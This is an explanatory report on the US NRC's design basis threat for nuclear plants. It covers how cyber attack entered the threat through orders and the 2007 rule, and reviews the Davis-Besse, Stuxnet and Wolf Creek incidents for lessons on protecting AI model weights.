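# Cyber attackers in the nuclear design basis threat and the NRC cybersecurity rule

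## What a design basis threat is and how the NRC uses one

A design basis threat (DBT) is a regulator's description of the attacker that a site must be able to defeat. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian nuclear plants, writes the description. The companies that hold its licences (licensees) must build and pay for a defence that meets it. The term comes from engineering, where a designer chooses the earthquake or flood that a structure must survive. A DBT specifies a group of people with certain weapons, training and help. A licensee can then design its defences, practise them and be inspected against one standard, without anyone having to decide separately for each plant who might attack it.

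Design basis threats (DBTs) have been part of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) regulations since 1979, according to *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*. Most of their text concerns armed intruders, and the NRC added cyber attack only in the 2000s. This record is relevant to developers of advanced AI because an intruder can copy their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, over a network and then run the model. The NRC has spent about two decades requiring private companies to defend against cyber attackers and checking whether they do, which is close to what a regulator of AI security would have to do.

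### An attacker sized for a private guard force

Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff develop the design basis threat (DBT) from tactics that potential attackers have used, discussed or trained for, rather than from the worst attack imaginable, and law enforcement and intelligence agencies comment on the result. *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the NRC notice that revised the description after the attacks of September 11, 2001, explains that there is no theoretical limit to the attacks a person can conceive, so no site could defend against all of them. The DBT also depends on a judgment about how much defence the government may demand of a company. *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014), a Congressional Research Service report, quotes a 2003 NRC announcement that called the strengthened DBT the "largest reasonable threat" a private guard force should have to face under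 existing law.

The outer limit of the DBT comes from a 1967 rule. In it, the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, relieved nuclear plants of any duty to protect against attack by an "enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or another person. The NRC reads this as covering attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (NRC, June 2026) still describes the DBT as focused on non-state actors.

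The limit can keep an attack out of the DBT, but licensees may still have to prepare for its effects, as the case of aircraft shows. About 820 of the 919 public comments on the 2007 rule asked the NRC to consider shields of steel beams and cables around reactors, or something similar, to stop a hijacked jet. The agency refused to add air attack to the DBT because, it said, active defence would take military weapons such as anti-aircraft missiles. However, it had already ordered licensees in 2002 to prepare for the large fires and explosions that a crash could cause.

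### The two threats in 10 CFR 73.1

The public text of the DBTs, in the Code of Federal Regulations at 10 CFR 73.1 (*Purpose and scope*), describes two threats. The first is radiological sabotage, a deliberate act against a nuclear site that could endanger the public through radiation exposure. The second is theft or diversion of nuclear material that could be used in a weapon. Power reactors generally have to defend against sabotage. Category I fuel facilities, which hold large amounts of plutonium, uranium-233 or highly enriched uranium, have to defend against both.

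The two descriptions match almost word for word. The attackers may use open violence, stealth or deception. They may come as one group through one entry point, as several groups through several, as groups and individuals together, or as individuals each entering separately. The NRC gives them these attributes:

- Training: they have military skills and dedication, are willing to kill or be killed, and know enough to find the equipment they need to reach.
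- Insider help: an employee may give active help, such as opening a way in, disabling alarms or joining the fight, or may only pass on information, or both.
- Weapons: they carry suitable weapons, including hand-held automatic weapons with silencers and accuracy at long range.
- Equipment: they bring explosives and incapacitating agents that they can carry by hand.
- Vehicles: they can use land and water vehicles to bring people and equipment close to their target.

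Separate entries cover an internal threat, a land vehicle bomb and a waterborne bomb. Either bomb may accompany an armed assault. The last entry is "a cyber attack", with no attributes listed.

The text of the rule does not give a number of attackers. Before 2007 it used the phrases "several persons" and "small group", but the NRC removed both as highly subjective. To set the number it uses, the agency analysed hundreds of terrorist attacks over several years, including unusually large ones, and compared the results with the few known attacks on guarded facilities and with terrorists' own manuals. Several members of the public wanted a force comparable to the 19 hijackers of September 11. The NRC replied that it had considered both an official report that counted four separate but coordinated hijackings that day and the view of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) that they were a single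 act by four teams. According to Edwin Lyman's *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026), the agency did enlarge the assumed force after 2001. Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and has criticised the NRC's security rules for more than twenty years.

### Safeguards information

Adversary characteristics documents specify the size of the attacking force, its exact weapons and ammunition, and the size of its vehicle bombs. Only people with clearance and a need to know may read them. The documents contain classified information or safeguards information, which is unclassified security information that the law restricts. The restriction applies to anyone who produces or receives safeguards information, including non-licensees. Under the present rules, a company may store it only on standalone computers.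 The NRC now considers this too strict for unclassified material, and in June 2026 it proposed letting authorised people view safeguards information over networks with suitable protections.

The secrecy keeps useful facts from attackers, but it also keeps outsiders from judging whether the DBT is severe enough. The Congressional Research Service, citing news reports, says a staff proposal to add attacker capabilities to the restricted part of the description failed in January 2009, when the NRC's commissioners split two to two. Critics have argued that the DBT leaves out weapons terrorists commonly use, such as rocket-propelled grenades, but readers of 10 CFR 73.1 cannot check this.

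### Designing and testing a defence

Each licensee bases its site's defensive strategy on the DBT and sets it out in a physical security plan, a contingency plan for responding to an attack, and a guard training plan. A plant site has three zones: an outer area that the owner controls, a protected area within it that only some employees and monitored visitors may enter, and a vital area within the protected area that has further barriers. Current rules require at least ten armed responders to protect the plant's target sets, which are combinations of key safety equipment whose loss could seriously damage the nuclear fuel.

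The NRC tests the result with force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attacking team tries to reach and "destroy" a complete target set. By 1998, Lyman writes, the agency had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and at 27 of them the guards could not stop the mock attackers from achieving a simulated meltdown. The guards failed even though the owners had strengthened security before the tests. The NRC closed that early testing programme in the summer of 1998, under industry pressure by Lyman's account.

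Under a later programme, which Congress wrote into law in 2005, the NRC holds an exercise at every plant at least once every three years. In 2012 it carried out 23 of these inspections, 22 at power plants and one at a fuel facility. It found performance deficiencies in eleven, meaning failures to meet a requirement or commitment that the licensee could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. In one exercise the mock attackers destroyed or damaged a complete target set. The drop from 27 in 57 to 1 in 23 does not cleanly measure improvement, because both the programme and the assumed attackers had changed. Still, the exercises gave the NRC evidence about whether a defence would hold that it could not have got from reading the plans.

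### Which documents bind a licensee

A licensee's duties come from several layers of documents, only some of which are legally binding. Cybersecurity is a convenient example because it involves all the layers. Most of the steps below appear in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Cyber Security*, a December 2014 background paper.

| Layer | Example | Does it bind the licensee? |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The Energy Policy Act of 2005, in which Congress told the NRC to revise the DBTs and to consider cyber threats | Statutes can, but this provision binds the NRC |
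| Order | Orders that the NRC issued after September 2001 | Yes, if the order is addressed to that licensee |
| Regulation | The cybersecurity rule of March 2009, 10 CFR 73.54 | Yes, for every licensee within its scope |
| Regulatory guide | RG 5.71, January 2010 | No; the NRC offers it as one acceptable way to comply |
| Endorsed industry guidance | Guidance by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group | No; it is another acceptable way |
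| Site plan | The licensee's cybersecurity plan | Yes; once the NRC approves the plan, it becomes part of the operating licence |
| Inspection | NRC inspectors compare the plant with the rule and the plan | It adds no duty, but it is how the NRC checks the duties above |

The NRC can act faster by order than by regulation. It issued an order on April 29, 2003, to strengthen the DBT for the licensees it named, but did not put the general content into a regulation until 2007, after taking public comment. Guidance is optional when issued, but a licensee that copies a list of measures from a guide into its plan has committed itself to those measures, and inspectors may hold it to them.

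The restricted details of the DBT are in adversary characteristics documents, which the NRC classes as guidance. The NRC says that only the rule text contains the DBT with which licensees must legally comply. The agency can therefore revise the weapons or numbers in these documents after a periodic threat review without issuing a new regulation, as long as the change stays within the scope of the public text. Broad public wording gives it more room to do so, which is why the 2007 rule changed "up to and including" to "including" in the clause on weapons.

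In June 2026 the NRC proposed changing much of its security regulation, though the changes have no legal force until the agency issues a final rule. The proposal would replace many detailed instructions with performance-based requirements, which set the result and let each site decide how to achieve it. It would remove the minimum of ten armed responders and require licensees to provide "reasonable assurance" of protection instead of "high assurance". The NRC considers the latter only a change of wording, because its commissioners decided in 2016 that the two terms mean the same in function. Power reactors that need an armed defence would still have to protect against the DBT, and plants that comply today would not have to change anything. The NRC estimates net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over thirty years, depending on the discount rate, nearly all of it for the industry. The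 Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objected that the proposal's whole purpose was to save owners money and that it would make plants easier to attack. As of September 1, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed the final rule for January 12, 2027.

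### The plant systems at stake

A reactor makes heat from a nuclear chain reaction, and its fuel keeps giving off heat after the reaction stops. Defenders therefore have to protect the controls on the reaction, the cooling that keeps hot fuel from melting, and the stores of spent fuel, which remains highly radioactive. The plant's safety systems include the equipment that shuts the reactor down and keeps the fuel cool. A thick containment structure around the reactor is a further barrier, but the 2011 Fukushima disaster showed that containment cannot hold back all the radioactivity when cooling fails for many hours.

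Security systems include the alarms, cameras and door controls that guards depend on. Emergency preparedness relies on communications, including links to the outside authorities who would have to warn or evacuate the public. In the cybersecurity rule, the NRC groups all of these as safety, security and emergency preparedness (SSEP) functions, and includes equipment that is important to safety but is not itself a safety system. The rest of the power station, such as the turbine and the generator, is called the balance of plant. A fault there usually costs the owner electricity sales and releases no radiation, but it can force the reactor to shut down suddenly, which requires the safety systems to work.

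Plants run this equipment with a mixture of analog and digital controls. The NRC calls a digital device a critical digital asset if an attacker who compromised it could harm an SSEP function, and licensees keep these assets isolated from the internet. If a controller that opens a valve or stops a pump had a path to the internet, an attacker on another continent could try to operate it without getting past the plant's fences, cameras or guards. The NRC credits this isolation with stopping many cyber threats but still requires every power reactor licensee to carry out a cybersecurity plan. A technician can bring in malicious software on a laptop or memory stick, and a new component can arrive with it already installed.

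## How cyber attack entered the NRC's design basis threat, 2002 to 2007

Each of the two threats in 10 CFR 73.1 ends with the words "a cyber attack". The NRC added the words to the rule on March 19, 2007, but it had already addressed cyber attack in two orders, issued in February 2002 and April 2003, whose details it does not release. The proposed rule it published for comment in November 2005 did not include the words. Staff had added them to the draft by the time the commissioners began voting in November 2006. Public documents give these dates and the NRC's stated reasons but do not describe what the attacker can do.

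### Two orders with restricted contents

The NRC issued the first order, EA-02-026, on February 25, 2002, less than six months after the September 11 attacks. According to the agency's press release, *NRC Orders Nuclear Power Plants to Enhance Security* (2002), the order went to all 104 commercial nuclear power plants, and some of its requirements formalised steps licensees had already taken in response to NRC advisories. The NRC described the requirements as prudent interim measures and listed them in an attachment containing safeguards information.

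Later NRC documents describe a little of what the attachment required for computers. In its 2007 notice, the NRC wrote that the order had directed licensees to "consider and address" cyber vulnerabilities in safety and security. A later regulatory guide specified computer and communication networks, including modem access over telephone lines. Licensees therefore had to look for weaknesses in their own systems in 2002, but the NRC had not yet made a cyber attacker part of the DBT.

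Cyber attack entered the design basis threat (DBT) through the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's second order, EA-03-086, of April 29, 2003. The order, whose public text is *Issuance of Order Requiring Compliance with Revised Design Basis Threat* (2003), modified the licence of every operating power reactor and replaced the DBT in 10 CFR 73.1 with a revised one. Licensees had 35 days to report any requirement they could not meet or that would make the plant less safe. They had to submit revised security plans within a year and carry them out by October 29, 2004. A request for a hearing did not suspend the order.

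The public text of EA-03-086 does not mention cyber attack. The revised DBT is in another attachment, which the NRC withholds as safeguards information. The evidence for its cyber content comes from later accounts. In its *Backgrounder on Cyber Security*, for example, the NRC wrote that this order "for the first time" added cyber attacks to the threats that plants must be able to defend against. The Union of Concerned Scientists went a little further and wrote that the April 2003 order "established cyber attack characteristics", which suggests that it did more than mention cyber attack. A companion order, EA-03-087, also contained language on cyber attack.

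The NRC added this new threat to a system designed for physical security. The order required licensees to revise their plans for physical security, responding to an attack and training guards, none of which was a plan for protecting computers. Many of the addressees in the Federal Register (2003) copy are site security managers. In October 2004, about eighteen months after ordering licensees to defend against cyber attack, the NRC published a method for them to assess their own cybersecurity. Licensees had to finish carrying out their revised plans that same month. The NRC also gave them the results of pilot studies, and the Nuclear Energy Institute wrote guidance for setting up a cybersecurity programme at each site.

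The secrecy of the revised DBT drew protests at once. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission said in *NRC Approves Changes to the Design Basis Threat and Issues Orders* (2003) that it had acted after "extensive deliberation and interaction with stakeholders". Public Citizen (2003), a consumer advocacy group, objected that the public had received neither notice nor a chance to comment. With a Californian group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, it asked a federal appeals court to review the NRC's procedure under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how agencies make rules. The Center for Effective Government complained in *NRC Secrecy Unlikely to Lead to Security for Neighbors* (2003) that the agency was keeping even the unclassified parts of the DBT secret. The public text of the order did not reveal that it dealt with cyber attack.

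### The 2005 proposal left cyber attack out

In the Energy Policy Act, which became law on August 8, 2005, Congress told the NRC to revise the DBTs by regulation and to consider at least twelve factors. Most of the factors concern physical attack: several coordinated teams, suicide attackers, boats and aircraft, large explosives, long fires, and assaults on shipments of spent fuel. The word "cyber" appears once, in the second factor, which calls for an assessment of "physical, cyber, biochemical, and other terrorist threats". Congress required the NRC to consider these factors but did not require it to include any of them in the rule. The agency relied on that distinction when it left out attack from the air.

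The NRC published its proposed rule on November 7, 2005, mainly to turn the 2003 orders into a general regulation. It wrote that the proposed text reflected "all major features of the DBTs" and withheld only tactical and operational specifics. It gave suicidal attackers, insiders and waterborne threats as examples of factors it had included, and attack from the air as an example of one it had left out. It did not say whether it had included cyber attack, and the proposed text had no clause on it.

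This is hard to reconcile with the 2003 orders, which the NRC said already covered cyber attack. In 2007 the agency explained that the proposal had "implied" a cyber attack capability, but it did not identify the words that implied it. The closest wording in the proposal is general, such as "attack by stealth, or deceptive actions". The attributes listed after it describe people who arrive at the site in person with weapons, hand-carried equipment and vehicles, so a member of the public would have had little reason to read the passage as describing a hacker.

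### Comments, votes and the final text

Of the 919 comments on the proposal, at most three raised cyber attack. One commenter argued in detail that the NRC should engage independent experts to assess the full range of a plant's computer systems and what could happen if someone exploited their weaknesses. The commenter wanted the agency to then build the findings into the DBT, along with a procedure for quickly detecting an attack and restoring key computer functions. Two others included cyber attack in a list of threats that the regulations did not reflect.

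The Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied that it agreed, and added a three-word clause making cyber attack an explicit element of the DBTs. The commenter had asked for an independent assessment, a threat description based on it and a recovery procedure, but the reply did not address the request for an assessment. For protective measures, it pointed to a separate October 2006 proposal on power reactor security, which contained a draft section on computers and communication networks and led to the 2009 cybersecurity rule.

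The NRC gave several reasons for adding the clause:

- The *National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace*, a federal document of February 2003, suggested that cyber threats would probably grow in both capability and frequency.
- Licensees had already started cybersecurity programmes under the earlier orders.
- The agency had drafted protective measures in its October 2006 proposal.
- Congress had told it to consider cyber threats.

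The NRC also cited intelligence and law enforcement information, which it did not describe. These are all reasons to expect cyber attacks, but none indicates how capable an attacker to plan for. The public comment probably prompted the clause but was not the main reason for it, since the NRC had already been requiring licensees to deal with cyber attack for four years. Because of that existing requirement, the agency calculated that the clause would cost existing licensees nothing extra and would not require them to change their approved security plans. The clause's main legal effect was to extend the duty to future licensees, whom the orders did not cover.

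The voting record indicates that the cyber attack clause appeared between February 22, 2006, when the comment period closed, and November 13, when the five commissioners began voting on a staff draft that already listed cyber attack as an explicit element. Voting ended on December 13, and the commissioners' comments are in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Final Rulemaking to Revise 10 CFR 73.1, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Requirements* (2007). Chairman Dale Klein wrote that he fully supported the addition, and Commissioner Edward McGaffigan called it "both appropriate and necessary". None of the others objected to it. Commissioner Gregory Jaczko disapproved other parts of the rule because he wanted it to cover several vehicle bombs at once and attackers who arrive by air. The commission affirmed the rule on January 29, 2007, and it took effect on April 18.

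Between the proposal and the final rule, the NRC also rewrote the description of the armed force. The proposal described a force "capable of operating as one or more teams". Some commenters warned that the word "or" might let a licensee prepare for a single team and ignore the possibility of three. The NRC did not accept that the phrase was ambiguous, but replaced it with a list of four ways the attackers might divide among entry points, saying it wanted to state the requirement as clearly as possible. It made no similar effort with the cyber clause, which first appeared after the comment period, so the public could not comment on it.

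### The cyber clause beside the others

The table compares the entries for radiological sabotage in the 2007 rule. The entries for theft have almost the same wording, and the cyber clause is identical in both.

| Entry | Length in words | What a defender learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Armed assault | About 190 | Three styles of attack (violence, stealth, deception), four ways of dividing the force, and five sets of attributes: training and knowledge, insider help, weapons, hand-carried equipment, vehicles |
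| Land vehicle bomb | 13 | The attackers have a bomb, it comes by land vehicle, and an external assault may accompany it |
| Waterborne vehicle bomb | 13 | The same, by water |
| Internal threat | 3 | The threat comes from inside |
| Cyber attack | 3 | The attack is a cyber attack |

By this count, a licensee learns twelve things about the armed attackers, three about each bomb and one about the cyber attacker. The bomb entries omit the bomb's size, but a licensee still learns that it must keep vehicles at a distance and that a bomb may begin an assault. The cyber entry doesn't link a cyber attack to an assault, so a licensee cannot tell from the rule whether to expect a hacker working alone or one who disables the cameras while an armed group cuts the fence.

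The cyber attack entry is short partly because of how the NRC drafted these entries. The internal threat entry is just as short, because in 2007 the NRC deleted the words "of an insider, including an employee (in any position)" to give itself more flexibility. However, the armed assault entry also covers insiders and gives examples of what they might do. No other part of 10 CFR 73.1 gives similar detail about cyber attackers.

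### The NRC's description of a cyber attack

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained "cyber attack" in only one sentence of the 2007 notice, in a commentary that compares the old and new texts and is not part of the regulation. It described a cyber attack as the capability to exploit vulnerabilities in a site's computer and communications systems to change or destroy data and program code, shut users out of systems, or stop a computer and the equipment it controls from working.

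Because this description covers effects, a licensee can use it to decide which computers to protect, by asking what would happen if someone altered the program in a pump controller or locked the guards out of their alarm displays. How strong the protection has to be depends on the attacker's skill, time and resources, and the NRC specified none of these. Its description fits both an amateur who spends a weekend trying a published hacking tool on an old modem line and a paid team that spends two years studying one model of controller and writing software to defeat it. A password and a software update might stop the amateur but would be unlikely to stop the team.

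The description also does not specify whether the attacker gets in over a network, through an employee or through a supplier's equipment. It does not include copying information, although stolen guard schedules could help an armed group. This omission would be serious for an AI developer, since copying is the main danger to model weights.

### What the restricted guidance may add

Some of the missing detail may be in nonpublic documents. When the NRC issued the 2007 rule, it was preparing two regulatory guides to go with the adversary characteristics documents. RG 5.69, on radiological sabotage, contains safeguards information, and RG 5.70, on theft, is classified. The agency wrote that its restricted documents treat sabotage and theft differently, although the legal requirements are the same, and that the differences are classified. Since the 2003 order apparently set out characteristics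 of a cyber attack, the later guidance probably does too.

An outsider cannot know whether these characteristics are a single sentence or a full profile, whether they include skill and resources, or when the NRC last revised them. The private guard force standard is not much help in guessing, because in 2007 the NRC justified it partly by the weapons that the law allows guards to carry. That reasoning does not obviously apply to computer defences, which a company can generally buy and run without special legal authority.

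The 2007 rule also turned the details of the threat into guidance. Under the 2003 order, the restricted attachment containing them had itself been the threat that licensees had to meet. The order was to remain in effect until the commission decided otherwise, so existing licensees kept their earlier obligations when the rule took effect. For a future licensee, to whom the order did not apply, 10 CFR 73.1 would contain only three binding words on cyber attack.

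### Should the public clause have been longer?

The NRC justified brevity on grounds of secrecy and durability. Its 2005 proposal argued that each published detail of the assumed attacker's capabilities is one more that a real attacker is likelier to exploit. Someone who knows the largest bomb a plant can withstand can bring a larger one, and a published limit on a hacker's assumed skill could help an attacker in the same way.

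Durability may matter even more for cyber attack, because computer systems change faster than regulations do. The 2007 rule took sixteen months from proposal to publication, and it came almost four years after the order it was based on. It removed the phrase "four-wheel drive", which had limited the vehicles in the old rule. If the NRC had written its 2002 concern about modems into the regulation, it would probably have had to remove that as well. Commissioner Peter Lyons made a similar point about aircraft in his vote. He thought it generally unwise for regulations to become "overly focused on a specific threat" while threats are changing.

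Secrecy is a weaker justification for this clause than for the DBT as a whole. The NRC publishes the armed attackers' general attributes, reasoning that the public has a stake in the plants' security and should know what kinds of attack they must resist. It could have published the cyber attacker's general attributes for the same reason.

The short clause also gives the NRC wide discretion that the public cannot see. Several commenters called the arrangement a secret rulemaking, because the agency could change the assumed attacker by revising a restricted document. It could replace a casual hacker with a well-funded team, or the reverse, as long as the result still counted as "a cyber attack". Jaczko noted in his vote that the commission had no public criteria for choosing the attacker's characteristics, and he proposed a public policy on how to choose them. His remark covered the whole DBT,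 but it applies most strongly to the cyber clause, because nearly all of that clause's content depends on the choice.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission showed drafts of the restricted documents to licensees, the Nuclear Energy Institute and the states of New Jersey and Illinois, which it considered to have a need to know, but not to other interested parties. Even with this access, the industry was uneasy about how freely the agency could revise the documents, and asked it to make them formally part of the rule so that changes would go through a public process. The NRC refused, partly because this might have forced it to disclose them, but it agreed that future changes would require a documented evaluation.

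The NRC could have taken a middle course by stating whether the cyber attacker has help from an insider, knows the plant's control systems, can reach equipment through suppliers or acts together with an armed group. These attributes are no more specific than the ones it publishes for armed attackers, and they would not have gone out of date as a reference to modems would. The NRC gave no separate reason in its 2007 notice for leaving them out.

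## Nuclear cyber incidents and why the attacker is hard to describe

In its public rule, the NRC tells licensees only to expect "a cyber attack". A fuller description would have to fit attacks that have happened, including three at nuclear sites that are well documented publicly. The Slammer worm disrupted computers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2003. The Stuxnet malware attacked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant from about 2007 to 2010. Intruders entered the business network of the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas in 2017. None is known to have released radiation. The attacks differ so much that it would be hard to cover all three with a single profile of the attacker.

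### Slammer at Davis-Besse, 2003

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. On January 25, 2003, the Slammer worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server 2000 database software. It sent 376-byte packets to random addresses, and each vulnerable machine that received one began sending packets of its own. Because the addresses were random, the worm could reach Davis-Besse without its author knowing the plant existed.

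The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had a firewall that blocked the kind of traffic Slammer used. According to an NRC information notice (2003), the worm bypassed it through a T1 line, a dedicated data circuit, that connected the corporate network to a consultant who supplied software for one of the company's servers. Slammer infected a server at the consultant's company, crossed the line into FirstEnergy's corporate network and spread from there to the connected plant network.

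Computers at the site slowed down in the morning. At 4:50 p.m. the operators lost the Safety Parameter Display System, a screen of key plant readings, for 4 hours and 50 minutes. By 5:13 p.m. they had also lost the plant process computer, which stayed down for 6 hours and 9 minutes. The worm did not affect the plant's control and protection functions, and OODA Loop (2003), a news site, reported that an analog backup to the safety display kept working. The reactor held no fuel at the time. The plant had been shut down since February 2002, when workers found a hole in the reactor head.

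Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw on July 10, 2002, more than six months earlier, but the plant's computer engineers did not know about it. The NRC's order of February 2002 had also warned licensees about outside connections that bypass network protections, but FirstEnergy's information technology staff had dealt with that part of the order without telling the plant's computer engineers. After the incident, the company installed the patch, put a firewall between the corporate and plant networks, and required staff to document every outside connection.

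The NRC and its critics disagreed about how serious the incident was. In a press release, the NRC (2003) wrote that neither of the lost systems affects safe operation. An NRC spokesman told CBS News that operators use both to monitor pressure and temperature during accidents, although neither formally counts as safety equipment. Edward Markey, then a congressman from Massachusetts, suggested in *Infection of the Davis Besse Nuclear Plant by the "Slammer" Worm* (2003) that the NRC had required the display because of monitoring failures during the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. He asked the agency what would have happened at a running plant, since "future computer worms will not be polite enough to attack only defueled plants". The NRC had told him that FirstEnergy broke no requirement, so he asked whether the requirements were too weak.

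Both sides had a point. Slammer could not have operated a valve or stopped a pump through the systems it disabled. But if an accident had happened that afternoon at a running plant, the operators would have had to manage it with less information.

### Stuxnet at Natanz, about 2007 to 2010

Stuxnet was designed to damage the gas centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium, which spin uranium gas at very high speed in groups called cascades. Each cascade at Natanz had 164 centrifuges. The security company Symantec found that the oldest known version of Stuxnet was in development by November 2005 and in circulation by November 2007. This version closed valves around the centrifuges so that gas pressure would build up inside and strain the rotors.

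Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, spent three years analysing the code. In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), he reports that the early version took over controllers in the plant's protection system, each of which could manage up to six cascades. While the attack ran, it fed the plant's software recorded readings from normal operation. A later version, which appeared in 2009, instead changed the speed of the rotors. It raised the speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for fifteen minutes. About a month later it slowed the rotors almost to a stop and brought them back up, so they passed through speeds at which they vibrate and can break.

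The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, and accounts conflict on how Stuxnet first reached them. NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019) reported the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant's finding that Dutch intelligence had recruited an Iranian engineer, who visited the site several times as a technician and brought in the malware on a USB stick around September 2007. DutchNews' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024) reported that in January 2024 the same newspaper gave the crucial role to a different man, a Dutch engineer called Erik van Sabben. According to SecurityWeek, the malware may have arrived with a water pump, and it is unclear whether van Sabben knew what he was doing. Michael Hayden, who led the CIA at the time, could not confirm the pump story because the information is still classified.

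The spread of the later versions is better documented, because each copy of Stuxnet kept a log of the computers it had passed through. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* traced about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones, at five organisations with a presence in Iran, between June 2009 and May 2010. NL Times described the five as suppliers of industrial systems to nuclear facilities. Virus Bulletin's *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (2014) reported that the logs place the start of every infection outside the plant, contrary to early reports suggesting that Stuxnet had escaped from Natanz by accident. Contractors or staff then probably carried it in on laptops or removable drives. By late September 2010 it had reached roughly 100,000 computers, about 60 percent in Iran.

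The extent of the damage from Stuxnet is less certain. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found from International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors' reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the peak number installed. In one section of the plant, operators had disconnected 11 of 18 cascades. Stuxnet is a plausible cause, but up to ten percent of Iran's centrifuges broke each year anyway, and output of enriched uranium rose during the same months. Albright and colleagues also calculated that fifteen minutes might have been too short for the rotors to reach the top speed set in the code.

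Stuxnet did not destroy the plant or stop enrichment. Langner argues that the attackers did not want it to, because steady losses that looked like poor engineering would delay Iran about as much as one large failure and would also demoralise its engineers. Press accounts attribute the operation to the United States and Israel, relying largely on unnamed officials.

### The Wolf Creek intrusion, 2017

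The account of Wolf Creek comes from prosecutors. In the Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2021), a grand jury charged three officers of Center 16, a unit of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), with a hacking campaign against energy companies that ran from 2012 to 2017. An indictment contains allegations, which prosecutors would still have to prove at trial. This one is unusually detailed about how the intruders worked towards a single nuclear plant:

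- July 2012: they researched targets on the IAEA's website, including a page that listed Wolf Creek among American nuclear organisations.
- December 2012: they broke into the website of a consultancy that serves nuclear operators and took the usernames and passwords of more than 10,000 people, some of them at Wolf Creek and the NRC.
- Early 2014: they broke into a server at a construction company in Michigan, where they later created administrator accounts for themselves.
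- February and March 2017: they used one of those accounts to set up email addresses for invented employees of the construction company.
- May 5, 2017: within about five minutes, they emailed seven Wolf Creek employees in the name of a controls engineer looking for work.
- May 11, 2017: they entered Wolf Creek's network with one employee's credentials and planted malware within minutes.
- May 18 to 29, 2017: they used a second employee's account.

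The emails had a CV attached. When someone opened it, the computer tried to fetch a file from a server the intruders controlled, and in doing so could send them the person's username and a scrambled form of the password. The intruders could then try to work out the password by guessing. At most of the American organisations where someone opened the attachment, either a firewall blocked that type of outgoing traffic, which prevented the theft, or staff dealt with the problem before the intruders could use what they had stolen.

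At Wolf Creek, the intruders reached the business network, which had no direct connection to industrial control equipment. Prosecutors do not allege that the intruders touched the reactor's controls. The alleged aim was to gain lasting access to energy companies so that the Russian government could damage their systems later "if it wished". The Union of Concerned Scientists, commenting on press reports of hacking at American nuclear plants, also concluded that the intruders seemed to have reached only non-critical systems.

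Wolf Creek was a small part of the campaign. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* reports that the fake emails targeted more than 3,300 people in over 500 companies and other organisations. Between 2012 and 2014, the same group had allegedly hidden malware in genuine software updates for industrial control equipment. It infected more than 17,000 devices by this and other methods, and one of the tampered updates was found on a control device at an American power plant.

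### The incidents in the terms of a physical DBT

The table describes each attacker in the terms a planner would use for an armed group. The first five fields match attributes in the NRC's public text. Time on site is not in that text, but guards need an estimate of it to know how fast they must respond.

| Field | Davis-Besse, 2003 | Natanz, about 2007 to 2010 | Wolf Creek, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
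| Number | Unknown author, who did not choose this plant | Five to ten core developers by Symantec's estimate, plus testers, managers and others | Three accused officers and an unstated number of colleagues |
| Equipment | A 376-byte packet | Malware that used four unpatched Windows flaws and two stolen certificates | Fake CVs, password-stealing software, other companies' servers |
| Training | Unknown; Microsoft had already disclosed the flaw | Expert knowledge of centrifuges and industrial controllers | Intelligence officers, who relied on deceptive emails and stolen passwords |
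| Route | A consultant's data line behind the firewall | First entry disputed; later, probably laptops and removable drives | Email from a construction company's hacked server |
| Insider help | Unwitting, from a consultant | Perhaps a recruited engineer; later, probably unwitting contractors | Unwitting, from at least one employee |
| Time on site | No people; the worm disrupted systems for hours | Perhaps brief visits by one person; months or longer for the malware | No people; 18 days in the business network |

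The attack route and insider help are the easiest fields to fill in, and a regulator could use them almost unchanged. The other fields either have no answer or have one that would not help a licensee plan.

#### Head count and copied tools

The number of armed attackers matters because each must come to the site, can carry only so much and can be in only one place at a time. Guards can stop them one at a time, so a planner who knows how many are coming can work out how many guards the plant needs. Software has no such limits. One program infected Davis-Besse along with vulnerable servers elsewhere, and Stuxnet's small core team produced code that ran on about 100,000 computers. A licensee that learned a hacking team had six members rather than three would not know what to change.

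People who had no part in writing an attack can also reuse it. Langner lists techniques that anyone could learn from Stuxnet, such as inserting code at the start of a controller's program and feeding false sensor readings to its operators. He expected software developers to package these techniques into point-and-click tools, so that only the first designer would need to be an expert.

Langner believes Stuxnet's developers needed a state's resources to gather intelligence, get into Natanz and test the malware, probably on working centrifuges filled with real uranium gas, so not just anyone could have repeated the attack. He estimates that well over half the development cost went into hiding it. An imitator who chose a more ordinary target and did not mind being noticed could avoid much of this expense.

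#### Preparation and remote access

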